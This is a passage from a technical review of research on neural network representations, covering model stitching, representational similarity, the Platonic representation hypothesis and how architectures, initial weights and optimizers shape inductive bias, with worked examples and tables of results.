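The map $S$, called the stitching layer, usually multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. Between two convolutional networks, it is normally a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same matrix at every position in the image. If both layers have 64 channels, $S$ has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 weights, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The stitching penalty is the error rate of $h$ minus that of B. A penalty of zero means the last part of B works as well with A's representation as with B's own.

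The test is informative only if $S$ can't learn the task by itself. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked this by using an untrained network with random weights as the first part. The penalty was high when they joined it at a late layer and low at the first few layers. Even a random network has lost little of the image by those early layers, so a low penalty there means little. They also show that the rest of the network must stay frozen, because when they retrained all the layers above the join, the result could fail to distinguish a trained first part from a random one.

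### The main experiments

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced the first convolutional layers of AlexNet with those of three networks in turn, all similar but not identical in design. One was trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet, one on Places (photographs of scenes), and one on both. They trained the stitching layer $S$ on ImageNet. The table gives the error rates on ImageNet in percent. The intact AlexNet had an error rate of 43%.

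| Last layer replaced | First part trained on ImageNet | On both | On Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

Without a trained map, the error was above 99%, because the channels of two networks don't correspond. With a trained map, the two ImageNet networks were nearly interchangeable up to the fourth layer. The Places network fitted much worse at the later layers, so different training data made the networks less compatible here than a slightly different design did.

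Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks that differed in their random seeds and tested them on CIFAR-10. The networks were ResNet-18 at several widths, the much deeper ResNet-164, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Joining a pair at any layer raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. They also joined an ordinary ResNet-50 to ResNet-50s whose layers had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, which raised the error by at most about 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA similarity scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but stitching raised the error by no more than 3 points.

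They call the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Their experiments support it mainly for networks that share an architecture, because nearly every pair they tested did. The exceptions were pairs of different widths. The first layers of a wide ResNet-18 improved a narrow one, but the narrow network's first layers did not improve the wide one.

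### Joining networks without training a map

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, joined networks of different architectures without fitting any map between them. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by how similar its representation is to each anchor's. If $e_x$ is the network's vector for input $x$, and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the relative representation is

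$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}), \dots, \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big)$$

Suppose one network represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input as (0.6, 0.8). The input's cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second network has learned the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the new input is (−0.8, 0.6). The cosines are again 0.6 and 0.8. A classifier trained on the first network's relative representations can therefore work on the second network's without adjustment, as long as the networks' original representations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or an overall change of scale.

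Real networks satisfy this condition only roughly. Moschella and colleagues trained classifiers on the relative representations from one pretrained image network and then tested them on those from another. The table shows the weighted F1 scores, in percent, of a classifier trained on features from ViT-Base, a vision transformer.

| Network that supplies the features | CIFAR-100, 20 groups of classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
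|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base itself | 91.9 | 78.9 |
| ViT-Small | 84.3 | 48.3 |
| ViT-Base combined with a ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 44.7 |
| RexNet (convolutional) | 76.8 | 30.8 |

The networks thus share much of the coarse arrangement of the images but less of the detail needed to tell 1,000 classes apart. Still, 30.8% is far above chance. With ordinary features instead of relative ones, the combined network scored 6.2% on CIFAR-100 and less than 0.1% on ImageNet.

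Exchanging parts among four language models (two versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa) also reduced accuracy. The average score fell from 88.1% to 75.9% when the classifier identified the type of a question, and from 48.9% to 33.2% when it predicted a review's exact star rating.

### What a trained map can hide

A stitched network can also succeed when its two parts rely on different information. Suppose every picture of a zero has a red background and every picture of a one has a green background. Network A recognizes the color, and network B recognizes the shape. A stitching layer trained on these pictures can turn A's signal for red into B's signal for a round digit, and the stitched network then classifies every picture correctly.

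Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran this experiment with colored MNIST digits and ResNet-18s. They successfully joined a network that had learned only colors to one that had learned only shapes, at every layer they tried. They then removed the digits, leaving plain patches of color. A network trained on gray digits scored 99.0% on its own task. With the color network as its first part, it sorted the patches with 100% accuracy, although they contained no shapes.

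They even did without the first network. For each of the ten digits, they chose a random vector, made 6,000 noisy copies of it and passed these through a stitching layer to the digit network, which classified them as accurately as it did real digits. A linear stitching layer can do this because it can send any ten linearly independent vectors to any ten targets. Accuracy fell when the noise was strong enough to make the clusters overlap. Stitching therefore succeeds only if the first part separates the classes, but it doesn't matter how. A random network usually fails because it doesn't separate them well, so using one as a control can't rule out that two trained networks separate the same classes by different cues.

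Smith and colleagues also found the effect with data other than digits, when they joined an ImageNet network to one that recognized ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound) of their songs. They paired ten kinds of photograph with the ten species and trained $S$ to produce the matching species. At the last possible join, the stitched network was right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own recordings. At the earliest join, it was right 15% of the time.

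Relative representations don't entirely avoid the problem. They don't require fitting a map to the task, but two networks that use different cues to separate the same classes could still place each input close to the anchors of its own class, which would make their relative representations look alike.

### Matching the representations directly

Instead of training $S$ on the task, one can ask it to reproduce the values that B's own first part would have supplied:

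$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_x \big\lVert S(A_{\le i}(x)) - B_{\le j}(x) \big\rVert$$

This is called direct matching, and it needs no labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared it with training on the task, using ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti), all trained on CIFAR-10. The first test stitched together layers of the same network, where any sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself. The second compared networks with different seeds, where each layer should best match the one in the same position. The table shows how often each method picked the expected layer, in percent. Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

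| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map trained on the task | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, judged by remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

Task-trained maps often made a distant layer look more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Model Stitching* that late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suggested that networks may keep more detail about the image than people had assumed. Balogh and Jelasity give a different explanation. They trained detectors to recognize the values that each layer normally receives. Most task-trained maps produced values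 that the detectors could easily distinguish from normal ones, yet the last part of the network still gave correct answers. In some cases $S$ started as a perfect map from a layer to itself, and training still moved it to abnormal values.

Direct matching can err the other way, as Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) point out in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, by penalizing differences that wouldn't affect B's output. They propose testing what the networks disregard as well as what they use. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until A's first part represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. Then they train $S$ on these altered images to reproduce B's behavior, and test the stitched network on ordinary ones. If A responds only to color, the altered image of a red zero may have the right color but no zero.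 B responds differently to it than to the original, so $S$ learns the wrong map and the stitched network fails the test, as it should. This method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed between ResNet-18s trained to use different cues.

Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity accept the failure of a task-trained map as evidence that two representations differ. Smith and colleagues reply that training might have missed a good map.

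### A comparison of 12,459 pairs of layers

Almudévar and Ortega's January 2026 study is the broadest test of stitching. They trained or collected 58 image networks with 14 architectures and compared 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, they trained maps in both directions and divided the stitched network's accuracy by the original's.

Stitching in the two directions often gave different results. This is expected, because a later layer may have discarded details that an earlier layer still has, and no map can restore them. A single successful stitch therefore shows only that A's representation contains what B needs, not that the two representations are equivalent.

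When a simple map could reconstruct each layer's values from the other's, the stitched networks nearly always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. But many pairs kept that much accuracy even when reconstruction was poor. With the same CIFAR-100 networks, layers were more interchangeable for sorting images into 20 broad groups than into 100 classes. Similarly, Moschella and colleagues' experiments showed larger losses on ImageNet.

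Almudévar and Ortega joined convolutional networks only to other convolutional networks and fully connected networks only to other fully connected networks, and they included no transformers. Their results therefore don't cover the largest changes of architecture. They also compared accuracies rather than individual answers.

### The same function with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far function and representation can come apart in a network simple enough to analyze. It has two layers and no activation function, so its output is $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, and its representation of $x$ is $W_1 x$. As Kornblith and colleagues pointed out, an invertible matrix $Q$ in one layer and its inverse in the next cancel out. The change

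$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

therefore keeps the function but, unless $Q$ only rotates or reflects, alters how similar the inputs look inside the network.

Suppose a network copies two numbers, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ both equal to the identity matrix. The training inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles, and so are their representations, which have a cosine of 0. If $Q$ triples the first number and the second layer divides it by 3, the network still copies its input perfectly, but the representations become (1.8, 0.8) and (2.4, −0.6), whose cosine is about 0.79. A linear stitching layer would join the two versions without any loss, while a comparison of similarities would show a difference between them.

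Conversely, two networks can have identical representations but compute different functions. This happens if they share $W_1$, but one network's second layer adds its two inputs and the other's subtracts them.

Braun and colleagues then asked what could favor one representation over another. Accuracy on new data can't, because networks with the same output for every input have the same accuracy. Robustness to noise in the inputs can't either, since that also depends only on the product $W_2 W_1$. Noise in the weights is different. If small random errors disturb every weight, an error in $W_2$ does more harm when the representation is large, and an error in $W_1$ does more harm when $W_2$ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error is, apart from a constant, proportional to

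$$\lVert W_1 X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. In the copying example, a $Q$ that stretches one direction by a factor $s$ contributes $s^2 + 1/s^2$ in that direction. This is smallest at $s = 1$, where it equals 2. The original network has a total of 4, and the version that triples the first number has 9 + 1 + 1/9 + 1, or about 11.1. Only rotations and reflections of the original reach the minimum, and they all give the inputs the same similarities. Braun and colleagues prove the general result: in a network of this kind with the least sensitivity to weight noise, the training data completely determine how similar the inputs' representations are.

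The weights and hidden values of networks with activation functions can also change while the classifications stay the same. The researchers trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then altered its weights until the hidden values for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class. In other tests they changed the weights in ways that exactly preserve the function, for example by adding units that don't affect the output. Several of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

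This may explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations even when the task doesn't require similarity. Common training methods, such as penalties on large weights, favor small weights and therefore solutions that tolerate weight noise. Braun and colleagues stress that this is an inductive bias, not a general rule. The recurrent networks with different circuits show that changing the activation function can still lead to different representations for the same task.

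### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes a network robust to tiny changes in its input rather than in its weights. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most harm and trains the network to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

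Jones, Springer and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks with different architectures are more similar when they are more robust. According to Athanasiadis and colleagues, Jones's team measured CKA on images reconstructed from a network's representations. These images keep the features the network responds to but not necessarily any others, so features that merely occur together in ordinary photographs don't raise the score. A plausible reason for the result is that adversarial training rules out cues that a tiny change can reverse, leaving fewer cues on which the architectures can differ.

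Athanasiadis and colleagues found that robust and ordinary networks are less functionally alike than earlier stitching experiments had suggested, once the test takes account of what each network ignores.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola at MIT proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. The Decoder's *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* summarizes it as the claim that models represent data more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. According to the hypothesis, these representations converge on a statistical model of the reality that produced the data.

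*Are AI models escaping Plato's cave?*, a forum post about the paper, lists three reasons for expecting this. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation. Simplicity bias should lead different models to the same simple solution.

Alexei Efros of Berkeley disagrees with the hypothesis, though he advised three of its four authors. He thinks "they're wrong, but that's what science is about", according to *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, a Quanta article excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Efros and others think it is more useful to study where representations differ.

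The measurements themselves came under attack in 2026. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes work by Maria Brbic and colleagues, who argue that similarity scores can rise with the size of the models even if the models haven't learned the same structure. The inflation of CKA when inputs are few is an example. If two layers of $p$ units contain nothing but independent random numbers, the usual estimate of CKA from $n$ inputs is about

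$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

With 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,000, although the layers have nothing in common. Brbic and colleagues conclude that such measurement problems partly explain the apparent convergence on one universal representation.

Smith and colleagues object to treating successful stitching between models of different data as evidence for the hypothesis, because they consider it implausible that photographs, birdsong and random clusters reflect a shared reality. Their stitching experiments don't refute the hypothesis, which rests mainly on comparisons of representations.

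The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data...* reports that MIT researchers compared 59 models of molecules and materials and found similar representations across different architectures and training tasks. Some models read molecules as strings of characters, while others used the positions of atoms in space.

In 2026, researchers at Imperial College London compared seven leading models that predict how atoms interact. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes how they placed all seven in a shared space using anchor atomic environments, much like Moschella and colleagues' anchors. The models organized atoms in very consistent ways, and the researchers could stitch parts of their representations together. Given the birdsong result, the stitching alone would be weak evidence that the models had learned similar things. But the shared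 space also preserved trends across the periodic table, which arbitrary clusters would not be expected to reproduce. Models of atoms are also a favorable case for convergence, because the same physical laws govern all their training data.

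## How inductive biases decide when a change matters

Networks of different designs learn nearly the same function in some experiments but not in others. One way to explain this is to treat a design as a probability distribution over functions, and the training data as evidence that rules out some of those functions.

### A design as a prior over functions

A network with random weights already computes some function. If we draw the weights many times, some functions turn up often and others hardly ever. The probability of drawing weights $\theta$ that compute a function $f$ is the prior of $f$:

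$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim P_{\text{par}}}\left[f_\theta = f\right]$$

Here $P_{\text{par}}$ is the distribution of the random weights, so the prior depends on the architecture, the activation function and how the designer draws the starting weights.

A single unit shows how uneven a prior can be. Suppose the unit answers "yes" when $wx + b$ is positive, and $w$ and $b$ are random numbers between −1 and 1. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1 there are eight possible patterns of answers. "Yes" to all three and "no" to all three each have a probability of 1/4. The four patterns that change once, such as no, no, yes, each have a probability of 1/8. The two that change twice, such as yes, no, yes, are impossible because a straight line can't cross zero twice.

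Training data $S$ then turn the prior into a posterior:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

In the simplest version, the fit $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ gets every training example right and 0 otherwise, and $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that fit the data would produce functions with these posterior probabilities.

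The table applies this to two invented designs that label pictures. In the first training set, color and shape always indicate the same label. The second set adds one picture in which they indicate different labels, and the correct label is the one that matches the shape.

| Function | Prior, design A | Prior, design B | Cues agree, A | Cues agree, B | Conflict added, A | Conflict added, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
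| Label by color | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Label by shape | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| All others (none fit) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both designs fit the first training set perfectly, but design A almost always learns to use color and design B usually learns to use shape. Once the conflicting picture is added, only one function still fits the data, and both designs learn it, even though its prior in design A was only 0.01.

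### Simplicity bias in the prior

Real networks can compute far too many functions to list, so *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) stud ‌ies a small case, the yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions. The paper measures a function's complexity $K$ by how short a standard compression method can make its list of 128 answers. A list that repeats 0101 throughout compresses much better than an irregular one.

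Almost all functions are complex, since the number with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. But in ordinary networks the prior probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. A small change in how fast the prior falls would upset this balance. If it fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the functions with complexity 100 would together be $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable as those with complexity near zero.

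Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias of a ten-layer tanh network without changing its architecture, by raising the standard deviation of its starting weights from 1 to 8. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made errors on them. On the other 64, the version with larger starting weights did much worse when the correct function was simple, and both versions did badly when the function was very complex. Larger starting weights also hurt tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but barely changed the prior of ReLU networks.

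### Neural Redshift

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of a design that produce simplicity bias. They gave networks random weights, fed them every point of a 64 × 64 grid, and treated the outputs as a grayscale picture. They then split each picture into waves of different frequencies and calculated the average frequency,

$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k \rVert}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}$$

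where $|\tilde f(k)|$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A picture with strength 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 scores 1.9, and swapping the strengths gives 9.1. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on compression, gave closely correlated results.

Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. Complexity rose slightly with depth and weight size in GELU and Swish networks, and dramatically in tanh, sine and Gaussian (bell-shaped) ones. Width made no difference. Residual connections kept complexity low for every activation function, layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and gating raised complexity.

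The effect of weight size follows from the formulas. For any positive $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so in a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying a layer's weights by 10 makes the output ten times as large but leaves its shape the same. A tanh unit does change shape. As its input goes from −0.5 to 0.5, a unit with a weight of 1 moves from −0.46 to 0.46, and a unit with a weight of 10 moves from −0.9999 to 0.9999, which is almost a sudden step. Several layers of such steps can produce many abrupt changes. A sine unit with ten times the weight simply oscillates ten times as fast. That depth matters so little for ReLU networks is an experimental finding, which this argument doesn't explain.

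Untrained transformers showed the same pattern. Teney and colleagues had GPT-2 networks with random weights generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive with the standard GELU, more repetitive with ReLU, and less repetitive with tanh or sine.

These biases also predicted what trained networks learned. In one task, the network had to add several whole numbers and determine whether the remainder after division by $M$ fell in the lower half of its range. Smaller values of $M$ make the answer switch more often as the sum rises. ReLU networks learned the rule for $M = 10$, but for $M = 7$ and $M = 4$ they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Teney and colleagues then multiplied the input of each activation function by a constant $\alpha$, so that a layer computed $\phi(\alpha(Wx + b))$. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units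 learned all three versions when $\alpha$ had the right value. With Gaussian units, versions with more switches needed a higher $\alpha$.

Matching the task's complexity was not always enough, since some activation functions failed at every $\alpha$. A design can also have too little bias. Teney and colleagues built a network whose random weights gave every frequency equal strength. It fitted all the training pixels of a photograph, but its output on the remaining pixels looked random.

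ReLU networks can still compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights. After training a ReLU network to reproduce the photograph, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, and the network went back to computing a simple function. Tanh networks kept some of their complexity after shuffling, because part of it depended only on how large the weights were.

### Whether training samples from the prior

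Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a few examples. Nobody draws random weights until they fit, because even 30 yes-or-no examples would take about a billion attempts if each attempt were like guessing every answer by coin flip. The prior predicts what networks learn only if SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that random drawing would give.

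Early evidence that it does came from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which tested two variants of SGD on yes-or-no functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) ran a larger test. It trained a ReLU network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images, and each time recorded the network's answers to the same 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ possible lists of answers, yet a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs.

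The researchers compared these runs with a million samples from a Gaussian process, a model of the posterior that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of lists made up 90% of the samples, and the probability of a given list usually agreed within a factor of ten between the two methods. Two networks count as the same only if they give the same answer to all 100 images. Convolutional networks and LSTMs gave similar results, as did several optimizers, with small differences between them.

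With very little data, however, the training method can affect accuracy even when the architecture stays the same. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, drew random weights for a small convolutional network until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of zeros and sevens. These networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, while networks trained with SGD from standard starting weights averaged 96.3%. An earlier team had found no such advantage for SGD, and Peleg and Hein attribute that result to unusually large starting weights. With those weights, the loss was tiny as soon as a network fitted the images, so SGD almost stopped changing the network, and accuracy averaged only 83.6%.

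SGD improved nearly all networks even when it started from random weights that already fitted every training image, so it must add an inductive bias of its own. Peleg and Hein found that it favored boundaries farther from the examples. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not random drawing. Making them deeper hurt random drawing and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

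In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the two sides disagree because they used different amounts of data. They studied small image networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly and reach a given accuracy on new ones. For the basic design, the table compares the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training images perfectly with the average accuracy after gradient descent.

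| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The accuracy gap between random and trained networks generally shrank as the training set grew, including in a wider and a deeper design. But part of the shrinkage comes from both accuracies approaching 100%. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

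The optimizer may matter too. Adam and similar methods adapt the step size for each weight. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) suggests that these methods partly cancel the architecture's preference for simple functions, because their steps depend more on how the function changes than on how far the weights move. This could explain why Adam often generalizes worse than SGD, though any such effect was small in the 2020 experiments.

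The prior is therefore a good first approximation when data are plentiful, and the optimizer contributes most when data are scarce. Unfortunately, differences between priors should also have the largest effect when data are scarce.

### Choosing the starting weights by meta-training

Because the starting weights are part of the prior, a designer can change the inductive bias and keep the architecture. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, did this with meta-training, which searches for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. For each of many small tasks, the network takes one training step from the starting weights $\theta$, and the procedure then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the error on other examples of that task:

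$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{test}}(\theta')\right]$$

The procedure also learns $\alpha$, which sets the size and direction of each weight's step. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 networks (MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers) and compared them with networks that started from random weights and trained for up to 200 steps.

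The first task was to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from a few labeled pictures of objects that varied in color, shape, size and pattern. With five pictures, the networks that started from random weights scored between 63.5% and 71.7%, depending on the architecture, while the meta-trained networks scored between 82.3% and 85.8%. With 15 pictures, all four meta-trained architectures scored about 96%, within a point of one another.

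In the second task, a network saw five examples each of 20 handwritten characters and had to recognize new examples. Guessing would give 5% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent on alphabets not included in meta-training.

| Architecture | Random start | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
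| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

Meta-training nearly closed the gap between the transformer and the convolutional network, but only when it covered many kinds of alphabet. When it covered only ancient alphabets, the transformer fell behind even the MLP, while the convolutional network lost only five points. The convolutional network's built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture made up for the narrower training. The LSTM stayed far behind in every case, perhaps partly because it processed each picture as a sequence of 64 patches and had to store what it needed in a state of fixed size.

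The third task was to infer a function of the form $x \bmod m$ from noisy examples. When the networks were meta-trained on odd values of $m$ up to 39 and tested on even values up to 40, their squared errors were between 0.9 and 2.5, compared with 8.8 to 35.4 when they started from random weights. When they were meta-trained on values up to 20 and tested on values from 21 to 40, every architecture failed. The table shows the squared errors with 20 examples, in which the numbers were given as images.

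| Architecture | $m$ up to 20, meta-trained | $m$ from 21 to 40, meta-trained | $m$ from 21 to 40, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.22 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 0.29 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| LSTM | 0.07 | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

The LSTM was the best of the four on familiar values and the worst on unfamiliar ones, where it kept producing curves like those from its meta-training even though the examples clearly fit a different function. Meta-training had in effect given nearly all the probability to functions with small $m$. The meta-trained networks took only one step on each new task, so longer training might have partly corrected this.

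Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights, except on tasks very different from those used in meta-training. They compared average scores, not individual answers.

### When the data allow two rules

*Neural Redshift* reports a real experiment much like the invented example of color and shape. Teney and colleagues placed a band of uniform gray next to each MNIST digit and trained small networks to output a number proportional to the digit. The band's shade matched the digit in 97% of the training pictures and was random in the rest, so a network could do well using either the shade or the digit itself. The researchers then tested each network on pictures where only one of these cues was informative.

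For tanh, sine and Gaussian units, the constant $\alpha$ determined which cue the network learned. With a small $\alpha$, it relied on the shade, which is a simple function of the input. It did best on the digits with a medium $\alpha$ and worse with a large one. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a simple cue that only happens to accompany the right answer. Most reports of this involve ReLU-like designs, and a strong simplicity bias would explain why these designs are prone to it.

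Grammar allows a cleaner test, because the training data can be completely ambiguous between two rules. English speakers turn "The dogs will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) and a hierarchical rule (move the main clause's auxiliary) both produce this question. The rules differ on "The dogs that can swim will bark". The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dogs that can swim bark?", and the linear rule gives "Can the dogs that swim will bark?". If the training set leaves out every example on which the rules differ, both fit it perfectly.

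*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) describes six recurrent designs trained on such a set. On new sentences of the familiar kind, the best reached 99.9% accuracy. On sentences where the rules give different results, only one design, a gated recurrent network (GRU) with attention, strongly favored the main auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU used the first auxiliary almost every time. Even the GRU with attention didn't follow the hierarchical rule reliably, and no design got more than about 13% of the full questions exactly right.

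*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports that networks whose connections follow the sentence's grammatical tree favored the hierarchical rule. The researchers then added examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to one training set and examples that fit only the linear rule to another. They trained 100 ordinary GRUs and 100 tree-based ones on each set. Both designs now chose the correct first word every time, whichever rule the data supported, so the design had determined which rule the networks learned only when the training data fit both.

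Transformers trained only on ambiguous data tend to learn linear or counting-based rules, according to the survey of earlier work in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024). Pretraining on ordinary text can give them a hierarchical bias, and does so more readily when the text begins with child-directed speech. The variety of the data also matters. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found that transformers trained on one dataset with little variety did not generalize hierarchically at any depth tested.

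### Conditions under which a change should matter

A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting $m$ random training examples. Compare the correct function $f$ with a rival $g$ of this kind. On average, the odds that a network learns $g$ rather than $f$ are about

$$\frac{P(g \mid S)}{P(f \mid S)} \approx \frac{P(g)}{P(f)}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

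The design affects only the first factor, and the data aff
 only the second. Mingard and colleagues used the same kind of product to predict the complexity of the functions SGD would learn on seven-bit inputs. The predictions matched the main trends for both sizes of starting weights.

If the prior of $g$ is $R$ times that of $f$, the odds become even after about $\ln(R)/\varepsilon$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs on which $g$ is wrong. If $g$ is wrong on 1% of inputs, this takes about 690 examples when $R$ is a thousand and about 1,380 when $R$ is a million. Making the prior a thousand times less favorable only doubles the data needed, which helps explain why so many design changes do little harm in large training runs.

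A change should therefore matter when it substantially alters the relative priors of functions that fit the training data about equally well. Replacing ReLU with a sine does this, but replacing it with GELU alters the priors little, at least with respect to simplicity, so ReLU and GELU networks should often agree even where the data don't determine the output.

When data are scarce, $m$ is below $\ln(R)/\varepsilon$ for many rivals. This was true of the diffusion models trained on 1,000 faces, where small changes to the U-Net changed the images they generated.

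When the data are ambiguous, $\varepsilon$ is zero on every input of the kind used in training, so the second factor stays at 1 and the odds remain at $R$ however many examples there are. A million more sentences like "The dogs will bark" would not favor either rule, but even a small share of examples that separate the rules would favor one of them.

Inputs outside the training range have the same effect, because two functions can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. For example, the ReLU and tanh circuits handled ordinary distractors equally well but strong ones differently.

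Exact algorithms are hard to learn for two reasons. First, the correct rule can be complex for the network to represent and so have a tiny prior, as with modular addition in ReLU networks, where a learned wave-shaped activation function helps so much. Second, a nearly correct rule is hard to rule out. If $g$ is wrong on only 0.1% of single steps, the data needed rise tenfold, to about 6,900 examples for an $R$ of a thousand. Errors that rare still add up over a long solution.

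Limited memory can reduce the correct function's prior probability to zero, and then no amount of data helps. A recurrent network whose state is too small to hold a text can't copy it, just as the single unit above can never output yes, no, yes.

All these conditions treat training as sampling from the posterior. But SGD has its own bias, so a new design can also matter by changing which of the functions that fit the training data SGD reaches, even if the networks that fit the data are no better on average. This happened with Peleg and Hein's wider networks.

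## What the evidence has been used to argue about AI alignment

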